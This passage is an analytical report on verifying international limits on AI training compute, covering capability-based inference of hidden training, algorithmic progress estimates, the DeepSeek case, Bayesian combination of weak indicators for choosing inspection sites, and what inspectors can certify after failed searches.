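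Researchers measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One benchmark can only compare models within a narrow range of ability, because strong models all score near 100 percent and weak ones near zero. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They rated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and assumed that a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A single capability rating doesn't show where a model is specialized. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

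How far a model seems to lag depends partly on the tests used. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested V4 Pro, the newest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on the center's own suite it was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI (2026)). V4 scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, compared with 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 60.

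A developer can train on questions like those in a public test, or on the questions themselves, without making the model much better at anything else. In that case, an inspector who relied on published scores would overestimate the model's ability and the compute used to train it. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results. It also limited how much text each model could produce per task, a sensible precaution because a model with less training can partly compensate by reasoning for longer.

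The earlier model's compute is usually an estimate too, since developers rarely publish it. Epoch AI can estimate compute for only some of the models it tracks, and the first it estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. An agreement would help because the parties would have to declare the size of their large training runs, which could then serve as reference points.

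Developers do most of the computing for a model months before release, so inspectors also have to compare the model with declarations covering that earlier period. For the same reason, Epoch AI matches companies' research spending to models released one quarter later.

### How fast training methods improve

Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate depends heavily on a few models. They assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and that better methods lift the whole line. To find the slope, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, twelve models in all, because the models within a family differ in size but share methods and data. The average slope was 0.168, and better methods lifted the most capable models by 0.297 a year:

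e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6

The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives a rate of 20. After also allowing for statistical error, the researchers put the range at 1 to 50.

A MIRI researcher used a more direct method. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher measured how fast the least compute used to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. Depending on the score, it fell by a factor of 2 to about 30,000 a year. A weighted average of these factors is roughly 60, and the median is 16. After considering other studies, the researcher estimated a factor of 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

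Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, objected in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable. He first attributed the spread to two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute, but withdrew that point after the researcher left them out and still got 44 and 16. He also argued that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

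Even so, the MIRI researcher and Shah made similar forecasts. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp reached a score of 65 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI researcher expected some model to reach the same score a year later with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah expected 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction.

The published rates differ partly because the studies measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how compute turns into ability, so they excluded models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones. MIRI included those models because it was studying how quickly followers catch up. MIRI's question is more relevant to a verifier, who wants to know how little compute a follower could have used. But a verifier who uses MIRI's rate should not then lower the estimate further to account for learning from stronger models, since the rate already includes some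 of that effect.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress, which range from 1.1 to 300, and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that put the rate at only 3 or 4. The table applies these rates to the same example.

| Improvement per year | FLOP needed eight months later | H100s to do the undeclared part in 100 days |
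|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.8 × 10^26 | 110,000 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 59,000 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.2 × 10^26 | 33,000 |
| 20-fold (MIRI researcher's own view) | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10,000 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's highest figure) | 0.65 × 10^26 | None |

The declaration of 10^26 FLOP becomes plausible at a rate of about 32, which lies between MIRI's median and its average. Nobody currently knows whether the true rate is above or below that. The rate may also differ at large scale. One experiment that Epoch AI describes compared the transformer with an older design and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, though both runs were far smaller than 10^27 FLOP.

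The uncertainty matters less when the two models are close in time. Annual rates of 6 and 60 give answers that differ by a factor of 1.5 for a gap of two months, 4.6 for eight months and 100 for two years. The inference is therefore most useful against a country whose models match or beat the best in the world, and nearly useless against one that trails by two years.

The inference is also weak under a strict limit on training compute. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI proposes, then on either forecast a state could have matched V3.2-Exp within a year without breaking it.

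### Strong models from little compute

A country can also beat the average rate of improvement without hiding any chips. The best-documented way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute.

American developers say that Chinese competitors distill their models on a large scale. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an exchange averaged 2,000 words or word fragments, the total would be 32 billion, about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek first trained V4. The computing needed to train on it would hardly show in a declaration. Inspectors would need the American companies'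 help to check whether distillation explains a surprisingly good model, because the evidence would be in those companies' account records. A state accused of hiding a cluster might do best to admit to distillation that broke a company's terms of service, since that would help clear it.

Better training methods also spread between countries. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and a detailed account of its training, which any developer could use. General rates of improvement already reflect published methods like these, but a stolen method may put one country ahead of the trend for a while. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers while he secretly worked for a startup in China.

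A country that steals a model's parameters needs almost no training. It could train the model a little further and release it as its own. If it publishes the parameters, outsiders can compare them with the original's, though the result may be contested. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that statistical patterns in one of Huawei's Pangu models closely matched those in Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei denied copying it. If the country offers the model only through a website, outsiders can compare its answers and typical mistakes with the original's. This is weaker evidence, because distillation also passes these on.

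Developers can also merge several models that descend from the same original by averaging their parameters, which takes very little computing. The merged model is rarely much better than the models it combines. Inspectors should therefore compare a country's model with the best one that anyone can download. V4's parameters are public, so a country could offer a model no better than V4 without having trained anything.

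### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the next month. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes R1 as comparable to OpenAI's o1, released four months earlier, at a fraction of the compute cost. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million. Quartz (2026) reports that the claim unsettled markets, but it mistakenly attaches the figure to R1.

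Many observers thought DeepSeek's models were too good for so little hardware and concluded that it must be hiding chips. Estimates of its stock varied widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including types that were legal to sell to China.

DeepSeek's claim about V3's final training run has held up well. It reported 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip had to perform about 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is less than a well-run H100 achieves. DeepSeek also described setting aside 20 of the 132 computing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips. This makes sense on an H800 but much less on an H100, which has faster links.

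Other developers then trained strong models on little compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a Qwen model seven and a half months older that had used about ten times the compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 in 2020 but scored far higher on a standard test of general knowledge. DeepSeek did this earlier, but its results could be explained without a secret cluster.

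The critics' argument about cost was stronger. The $6 million covered only chip rental for one successful run, not salaries, failed experiments or earlier research. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000 and acknowledged using A100s in preparatory work. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the roughly 10^24 FLOP that the rounded estimates for the two models imply for this step.

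Sources still disagree about whose chips DeepSeek used to train V4, which came out as a preview in April 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's processors. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which relies on Reuters, reports only that Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of Flash, V4's smaller version, and that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's. According to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report says only that one of its techniques works on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

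An unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which it cannot legally buy. Reuters could not learn how the official knew (*DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*). The official said the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces that might reveal their use. Some observers thought V4's use of 4-bit numbers was such a trace, because Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips process them directly. 4o4-ai's *DeepSeek's new models are so efficient they'll run on a toaster* reports that the technology site The Register disputed this. A chip without 4-bit arithmetic can still store numbers in that form and convert them before computing, so the format does not identify the hardware.

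The capability inference does not settle the matter either. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), DeepSeek's report on V4, gives the Pro version 49 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any given word, and more than 32 trillion words or word fragments of training text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each fragment:

6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion = about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

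DeepSeek's figures imply that training V4 took about 10^25 FLOP, excluding later stages such as reinforcement learning. V4 matched GPT-5 eight months after it came out, using about a seventh of the 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP that outside estimates give for GPT-5. That implies that methods improved 19-fold a year, close to the MIRI researcher's estimate of 20-fold. At Ho and colleagues' slower rate, V4 should have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice what DeepSeek's figures imply. But if GPT-5 took half the estimated compute, the implied rate drops to about 7-fold a year, and the discrepancy with Ho and colleagues almost disappears.

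A verifier would find no convincing sign of hidden training in this case and would not expect one, because the A100s that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, bought before the export controls could have done 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in about three months. The American claim about Blackwell chips may be true, but the evidence for it has to come from intelligence about the chips themselves.

As far as anyone can check, DeepSeek told the truth about V3's final training run, but its critics were right that the advertised cost was a small part of the cost of developing the model. A verifier who had treated V3 in January 2025 as proof of a hidden cluster would have made a false accusation.

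### A model that nobody outside has seen

Outsiders can infer hidden training only from a model they can test, and a state that breaks an agreement has good reason not to release one. It could keep its strong model for its own use and publish a weaker one whose abilities fit the training it declared. A modest public model is therefore no evidence that a country has nothing better.

A government that uses a secret model may leave traces. Its hackers might start exploiting many unknown software flaws at once, or run far more intrusions than a team of their size could manage unaided. Such operations would show that the attackers have a capable model, but not where it came from. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to attack about 30 organizations. Investigators would have to rule out commercial, downloaded and stolen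 models before suspecting a secret one.

A sudden run of scientific results could also be a sign of hidden training. If a country's laboratories solved several long-standing problems in unrelated fields within a few months, it would be reasonable to suspect that they had used AI. But a government could hold the results back or publish them slowly under the names of real scientists. Britain hid its codebreaking in a similar way during the Second World War. It often sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy it had already located from decoded messages, so that the enemy would think the plane had found it.

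Researchers who stop publishing can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried articles on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A lack of publications is weaker evidence in AI, because companies routinely keep their methods from competitors. It would be more suspicious if specialists in training large models left several universities and companies within a few months without naming new employers.

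The operators of a hidden site also have to recruit staff to keep the cluster running, who may be easier to trace than the researchers. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for the data center in Inner Mongolia where the American official had said the banned chips were. The job advertisements supported the claim that DeepSeek had a data center in the region, but they did not show which chips were there.

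## Combining indicators and choosing sites to inspect

Most signs of hidden compute are inconclusive. DeepSeek's job advertisements, for example, pointed to a region but not to particular chips. A flat electricity load, a warm roof or an order for large chillers fits a hidden cluster, but also fits many legitimate buildings. Inspectors cannot visit them all, so they need a way to combine weak signs into a short list of sites.

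### How weak signs add up

Suppose inspectors have a list of 1,000 buildings that could hold a cluster, and exactly one of them does. They look for a sign that appears at 90 percent of hidden clusters and at 5 percent of ordinary buildings. Its likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18, so the sign is 18 times as probable at a hidden cluster as at an ordinary building. But about 50 of the 999 ordinary buildings will also show the sign, so a building that shows it has less than a 2 percent chance of holding the cluster.

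The reason is the low base rate, the share of buildings on the list that hold a cluster before anyone has looked for signs. Inspectors can update the odds with a simple rule:

odds after the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the odds go from 1 in 999 to 18 in 999, or about 1 to 55. Two more equally strong signs would each multiply the odds by 18, bringing them to almost 6 to 1, a probability of 85 percent. This calculation is valid only if the signs are independent, so that a building with one of them is no more likely than other buildings of its kind to show the next.

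Inspectors who visit only buildings with all three signs rarely waste a visit, but they miss the hidden cluster whenever any sign is absent, so a looser rule works better.

| Inspectors visit buildings with | Chance of catching the hidden site | Innocent buildings visited |
|---|---|---|
| One particular sign | 90 percent | 50 |
| All three signs | 73 percent | 0.1 |
| At least two of three signs | 97 percent | 7 |

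Raising the chance of finding the hidden site from 73 to 97 percent is worth seven wasted visits. Inspectors would start with the buildings that show all three signs. If they look for a sign and do not find it, the building is less likely to be the hidden site. A building with two signs has a 24 percent chance of being the hidden site if nobody has checked for the third, but only about a 3 percent chance if the third is known to be absent.

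The example assumes that a hidden site exists. If inspectors think there is only a 10 percent chance of that, the chance that a building with all three signs is the hidden site falls from 85 to 37 percent. A chip balance can help inspectors judge whether a hidden site exists, though not where it is. A large number of unaccounted-for chips makes a hidden site more likely, but if only 500 are unaccounted for, a search for a 2,900-chip cluster is pointless.

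The 90 and 5 percent figures are invented, because nobody has measured how often any sign appears at hidden AI clusters. Small errors in them matter. If each sign appeared at 10 percent of ordinary buildings instead of 5, a building with all three would have a 42 percent chance of being the hidden site.

### When one disguise defeats several signs

A violator who knows which signs inspectors use will look for a disguise that removes more than one. If a disguise makes two of the three signs no more common at the hidden cluster than at an ordinary building, inspecting buildings with at least two signs catches the cluster 9 percent of the time instead of 97. Requiring all three signs almost never catches it.

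An aluminum smelter could disguise a data center because it would explain a large constant load, a hot roof and an order for transformers all at once. A military base with its own reactor could also hide one. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts at their maximum rating. The load would not appear in grid data, the reactor would not need regular fuel deliveries, and the base's fence would keep visitors out.

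An innocent building can show several signs for a single reason. A cryptocurrency mine has a flat load, constant heat and a lot of cooling equipment. If 25 of the 50 false alarms in the example were mines that showed all three signs, a building with all three would have about a 3 percent chance of being the hidden site. Because more signs of the same kind would not separate the mines from the hidden site, inspectors would do better to visit each mine briefly.

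Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power, and one that looks unusual may not. That is reasonable for a large cluster whose owner has hidden only one of the two signs. But both signs weaken as a cluster shrinks, so a small cluster may not show up in either source even if its owner hides nothing.

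Indicators can also fail together if one government controls all the records behind them. Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods into those a country can use on its own, those that need the inspected state to grant access, and those that depend on agreements about hardware. Inspectors should not base a case entirely on methods that need the inspected state's help.

C4ADS showed in September 2026 how records from different places can support one another. Its researchers combined records of contracts, shipments and company ownership. They found restricted chips bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts and routed through companies that lacked the proper credentials. The shipments passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Hiding all of this would have required the cooperation of officials or companies in several countries.

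### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues apply the same idea of independent evidence to a whole verification system. They drew on 18 expert interviews as well as published research, and propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully built:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
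- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The main argument for having six layers is that they fail in different ways. If an operator extracts a chip's secret key, an engineer could still report the project, and if the staff stay silent, a sealed power meter could still record the electricity used. Baker and colleagues think that operators could get around the first three layers until researchers solve several technical problems. The other three need little new technology, but nobody knows how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how well they keep it.

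The technical layers mostly help find a hidden cluster by ruling out the declared sites, so they are less useful than one might expect from how many there are. The search for the remaining chips would rely largely on the three personnel layers, satellite images, and public information. Baker and colleagues class the last two as less robust supplements.

### What works at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare detection methods at four cluster sizes, with and without deliberate concealment. The table summarizes their analysis.

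| H100-equivalents | Satellite images | Electricity records | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Reveal the site | Show a very large load | Difficult to hide, but inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 10,000 | Usually reveal the site | Show the load among many similar ones | Inspectors cannot rule it out |
| 1,000 | Show cooling like that of a hotel or hospital | Show an ordinary commercial load | Needs little disguise |
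| 100 | Show nothing distinctive | Show nothing distinctive | Needs almost no disguise |

Of the two methods in the table, only satellite imagery can be used without the inspected state's cooperation. Permits, sales records and human sources can help detect sites of any size, although a smaller site employs fewer people and generates fewer documents.

The evidence for the table is thin. The boundary at 10,000 comes from the single satellite classifier that missed four small data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten say that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not to show the size below which it fails. The column on concealment has even weaker support because it is based on reasoning about what an owner could do, not on tests with disguised sites. They acknowledge that active concealment is under-investigated. Their paper also does not consider how governments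 would respond to a violation.

### AI 2040 and its secret project

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, contains an unusually detailed estimate of how much compute could stay hidden. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to control the supply of chips and place them in data centers that each side can inspect, which delays artificial superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

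Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports the project's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and chip makers' customer records can be used to trace others. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast episode about the plan, estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that owners could declare. Both figures describe what a well-run search could achieve, but nobody has carried one out yet.

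The project's analysis of covert projects assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both the diversion and the American effort to prevent it are competent. Under these assumptions, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. One reader put the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These estimates cover only the diversion and don't account for later years of searching for the hidden chips.

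In the scenario's branch about cheating, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's total is used for AI research and development, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth as much compute as the open ones. The AI Futures Project therefore expects the covert project to progress slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

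By other measures, 500,000 H100-equivalents is a lot of compute. They could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 58 days at 40 percent utilization. They would draw 500 megawatts if they were H100s, or about 110 megawatts at the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google's newest buildings in 2028.

The amount is also plausible. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. That was over 3 percent of the world's stock at the time, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to go untraced. In a world stock of 200 million chips, the same amount would be 0.3 percent. The hidden share would fall as the stock grew, even if inspectors never found any of the smuggled chips. This would reassure a government only if it judged the danger by comparing hidden compute with declared compute.

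The scenario includes a covert Chinese program under a hydroelectric dam, which the AI Futures Project thinks would probably fail. A dam is a disguise that weakens several signs at once, because it supplies cooling water and power that never reaches the grid, and people expect to see tunnels there.

The longer a covert cluster runs, the more likely inspectors are to find it. Defenders of the scenario said in a discussion that a covert project of this size would very likely be discovered, and that by 2040 better lie detectors and ways of monitoring AI would remove most remaining doubt. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of finding the project each year, it would have a 31 percent chance of staying hidden from the start of 2029 to 2040. With a 20 percent yearly chance, it would have about a 9 percent chance. These figures assume that each year's chance of discovery is independent of the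 others. If the disguise that worked in the first year keeps working, later years add little to the chance of discovery.

### Objections to the estimate

Critics of *AI 2040* mostly accept that a secret project would have little compute, but dispute whether that makes it harmless. One commenter argued that researchers will probably publish a method that makes AI dangerously capable on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict the sharing of such research. One of the scenario's creators replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Others pointed out that the plan does try to slow the improvement of training methods.

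Astral Codex Ten concedes that if scattered academic computers could train a dangerous AI, no agreement could work without trust, because anyone might be hiding a few. The plan's authors hope to finish before then. They also plan to expand declared compute, reasoning that better methods leak to secret projects but chips do not. This would leave a cheater further behind, but one objection is that if the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly use the extra chips for the dangerous research they had been preventing.

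A commenter noted that two governments could also both cheat if they had access to a very efficient method and kept it from the public. Each could use it without the other's knowledge, and neither would need a large hidden cluster.

Any system for combining evidence also relies on someone to judge, for example, whether a discrepancy in the chip count is a clerical error or part of a covert project, and that person may be under pressure not to endanger the agreement. Inspectors can limit the effect of this pressure by agreeing in advance on how strong the evidence must be before they ask for a visit. A rule such as "any two of three signs" is crude, but an official would have to break it openly to ignore the result.

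### Insiders and intelligence agencies

An engineer who has worked at a hidden cluster can tell inspectors where it is, while a combination of weak signs may not. Scher and Thiergart think spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews could all be in use within a year. The chance that someone talks grows with the number of people involved. If each employee independently had a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, a site with 100 staff would have a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 staff only 18 percent. In a state that punishes informers' families, the true chances may be far lower. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human sources will matter more as AI produces more disinformation and noise. But the article adds that security services may use AI to predict where case officers will operate,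 which would make meeting those sources more dangerous. The Institute for Progress has proposed that intelligence agencies build their own compute monitoring. That would free a government from relying on another state's declarations, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence hard to check. Inspectors should therefore use a rival's tip to choose a site and rely on the visit for proof.

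### From a lead to a visit

The easiest next step is to ask the state what the building is for. Inspectors can check many answers from outside. For example, a cold store should use more power in summer, and a factory should receive raw materials. But asking also warns the owner, so inspectors should order satellite images and thermal measurements first, and keep watching for trucks afterward.

If the answer does not settle the matter, inspectors need the right to enter the site. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten class these inspections among the checks on facilities already under control, so a proposal that includes them may not give inspectors the right to enter an undeclared building.

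The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides the clearest model of such a right. Any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a request amounts to a public accusation. IAEA complementary access, which requires no accusation, may be a better model for routine doubts about an AI site.

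Inspectors need to reach a suspected data center faster than most chemical plants because chips are easier to remove. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. If two people can disconnect and load one in half an hour, 50 people could strip a 10,000-chip site in about a day and a 2,900-chip site in about seven hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside the site. An AI agreement would need much shorter limits, or inspectors at the gates to record every vehicle that leaves.

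Inspectors could find evidence even in an emptied building, because the owner could not remove the transformers, pipes, chillers and heavy power cables in a day. A warehouse wired to deliver 40 kilowatts to each rack, with cooling to match, has no obvious use except dense computing. If the servers are still there, inspectors should power up a random sample to verify the chips' identities, since labels can be false. They would then compare the chips with the national registry and ask the operator for job logs, staff lists and electricity bills.

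### Military sites

Under "managed access", the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a government protect secrets during an inspection by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers, as long as it still tries to address the inspectors' concerns. Inspectors looking for AI training could accept covered screens and locked storage drives, but switching off and covering the servers would defeat the purpose of the visit, which is to examine the computers.

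Inspectors could sometimes rule out a large AI cluster without entering a secret building. If they can measure all the power lines and generators that serve a base, and these deliver only 3 megawatts, the base cannot be running 10,000 H100s. It could still be running 2,900, which is enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. To find clusters of that size, inspectors would have to choose rooms at random and check them for AI chips.

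### What a refusal tells

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, and that other parties could presume the refusing government is hiding a more serious one. Whether that presumption is fair depends on how often innocent governments refuse.

A refused inspection is stronger evidence of a hidden cluster at a commercial warehouse than at a military base. Suppose a government hiding a cluster would refuse a visit 95 percent of the time. An innocent government might refuse visits to half its military bases, so a refusal there has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. If a base had a 24 percent chance of holding the cluster based on other indicators, a refusal would raise that to 38 percent. An innocent government would have less reason to refuse a visit to a warehouse. If it did so 2 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio would be almost 50, and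 a refusal would raise the same 24 percent chance to 94 percent.

Refusing an inspection is stronger evidence of a violation if innocent governments lose little by accepting one. Managed access helps by protecting their secrets, and a penalty for refusing, such as losing access to new chips, gives them another reason to accept. A violator might still refuse and take the penalty, or agree to the visit and move the servers during the notice period.

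## Whether inspectors can certify that nothing is hidden

Many visits will turn up nothing, and inspectors will then have to write a finding. Other governments will rely on it when deciding whether to keep obeying the agreement, so its exact wording matters.

### Three findings an inspector could sign

No inspector could honestly certify that a state has no hidden compute. A single forgotten server room or workshop full of gaming cards would make that certification false, and no known method can find every such site.

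Inspectors can support a narrower finding, such as that a state has no hidden cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents, in two ways. A chip balance sets an upper limit on hidden chips, within the error of the count. On today's public figures, that limit is the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced, more than three times what a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days requires. A search of buildings and records gives only a probability of detection, so inspectors would have to state the cluster size, the chance that they would have found such a cluster, and the date.

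"We found no indication of hidden compute" is only the result of a search, so it doesn't establish that a country has no hidden compute. It would be true even if the inspectors had visited no sites. Readers can judge it only if they also know which places the inspectors visited, which records they saw and which requests the state refused.

The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 2014 chapter by Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, quotes the agency's statement for 2010. The agency had found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" in 58 states. On this basis it drew its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in those states remained in peaceful activities. For states without an Additional Protocol, the agency concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

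The weak point in the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusions is the step from finding "no indication" of undeclared nuclear material to concluding that "all" nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The agency does not publish an estimate of how likely it was to find a secret plant in a given country, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough its inspections were in a given year. But governments can act on a yes or no, and a published 3 percent doubt about a named country would look like an accusation. An AI inspectorate could be more open, because it could state the cluster size its finding applies to without accusing anyone.

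### What a failed search is worth

Let p be the probability that a hidden cluster exists before the search, and d the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of hiding a cluster, and inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding a cluster that exists. Out of 100 such countries, ten have a hidden cluster and inspectors find eight of them. Of the 92 countries where they find nothing, two, or about 2 percent, are still hiding one. If inspectors have only a 50 percent chance of finding a cluster, about 5 percent of the countries where they find nothing are hiding one. If they have a 5 percent chance, which may be an overestimate for a disguised 3-megawatt site, the figure is 9.5 percent, so a search that finds nothing tells them almost nothing beyond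 the original 10 percent estimate.

Yearly searches that find nothing further lower the probability that a hidden cluster exists, but by much less if some hiding places are beyond the reach of every method the inspectors use. The table starts from a 10 percent probability that a hidden cluster exists and a 50 percent chance that inspectors would find it in the first year. In the last column, 30 percent of hidden clusters are in places that no method can reach.

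| Years of failed searches | Remaining probability, independent searches | Remaining probability, some places out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 2 | 2.7 percent | 3.8 percent |
| 3 | 1.4 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 5 | 0.3 percent | 3.2 percent |

In the last column the doubt never falls below 3.2 percent, however long the inspectors continue. Only a new kind of evidence would lower it further, such as an insider's account, which does not depend on how well the building is disguised. An honest state can also start hiding compute later. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that it builds a hidden cluster, even independent searches with a 50 percent chance of finding the cluster leave a permanent doubt of about 1 percent.

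Nobody has measured d for AI clusters. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the defense publication *War on the Rocks*, proposes tests with agreed assumptions about the cheater, disclosed funding and independent replication. For example, one government could set up ten disguised mock sites and let the other's inspectors look for them. If they found eight, the best estimate of d would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 44 to 97 percent. If the probability of a hidden site was 10 percent before a real search, it could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 6 percent after the search found nothing.

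A government's initial estimate of the probability that a hidden data center exists matters as much as the search. If a search with an 80 percent chance of detecting a hidden data center finds nothing, a government that started at 50 percent should still put the probability at 17 percent, and one that started at 90 percent should still put it at 64 percent.

### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and the uranium core of a seventh, then dismantled them before it submitted to inspections. By September 6, 1991, ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect, it had melted down the uranium and returned it to the country's civilian nuclear corporation. In October it declared the material to the IAEA without mentioning the bombs. The agency's member states had asked it to take the unusual step of checking whether the declaration was complete.

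The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that inspectors visited every place they asked to see. They examined operating records going back to the mid-1970s, which South Africa could legally have destroyed after five years. Their uranium-235 calculations for two enrichment plants did not balance, which they thought poor measurement might explain. They "found no evidence" that the list of sites or the inventory of material was incomplete.

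The inspectors had come close to the weapons program. A tip led them to Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal building that their hosts described as a store and workshop. South Africa had dug two shafts for underground nuclear tests at Vastrap in 1976 and 1977 before abandoning the site. Officials also mentioned a canceled research reactor near Mossel Bay, which had been planned partly for the possible production of plutonium and tritium for weapons. The inspectors did not go there because nobody had built anything. Neither of their lists of places visited includes the Circle, the complex about 15 kilometers from the country's main nuclear center where South Africa had made most of its bombs.

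On March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's nuclear weapons program. The 1992 finding had been accurate, since the bomb uranium was in the declared inventory, but it did not mean that South Africa had never built a bomb. Similarly, a state could finish a forbidden AI training run before an agreement begins, erase the logs and declare every chip. Inspectors could truthfully certify its chip declaration, but the state would still have the model.

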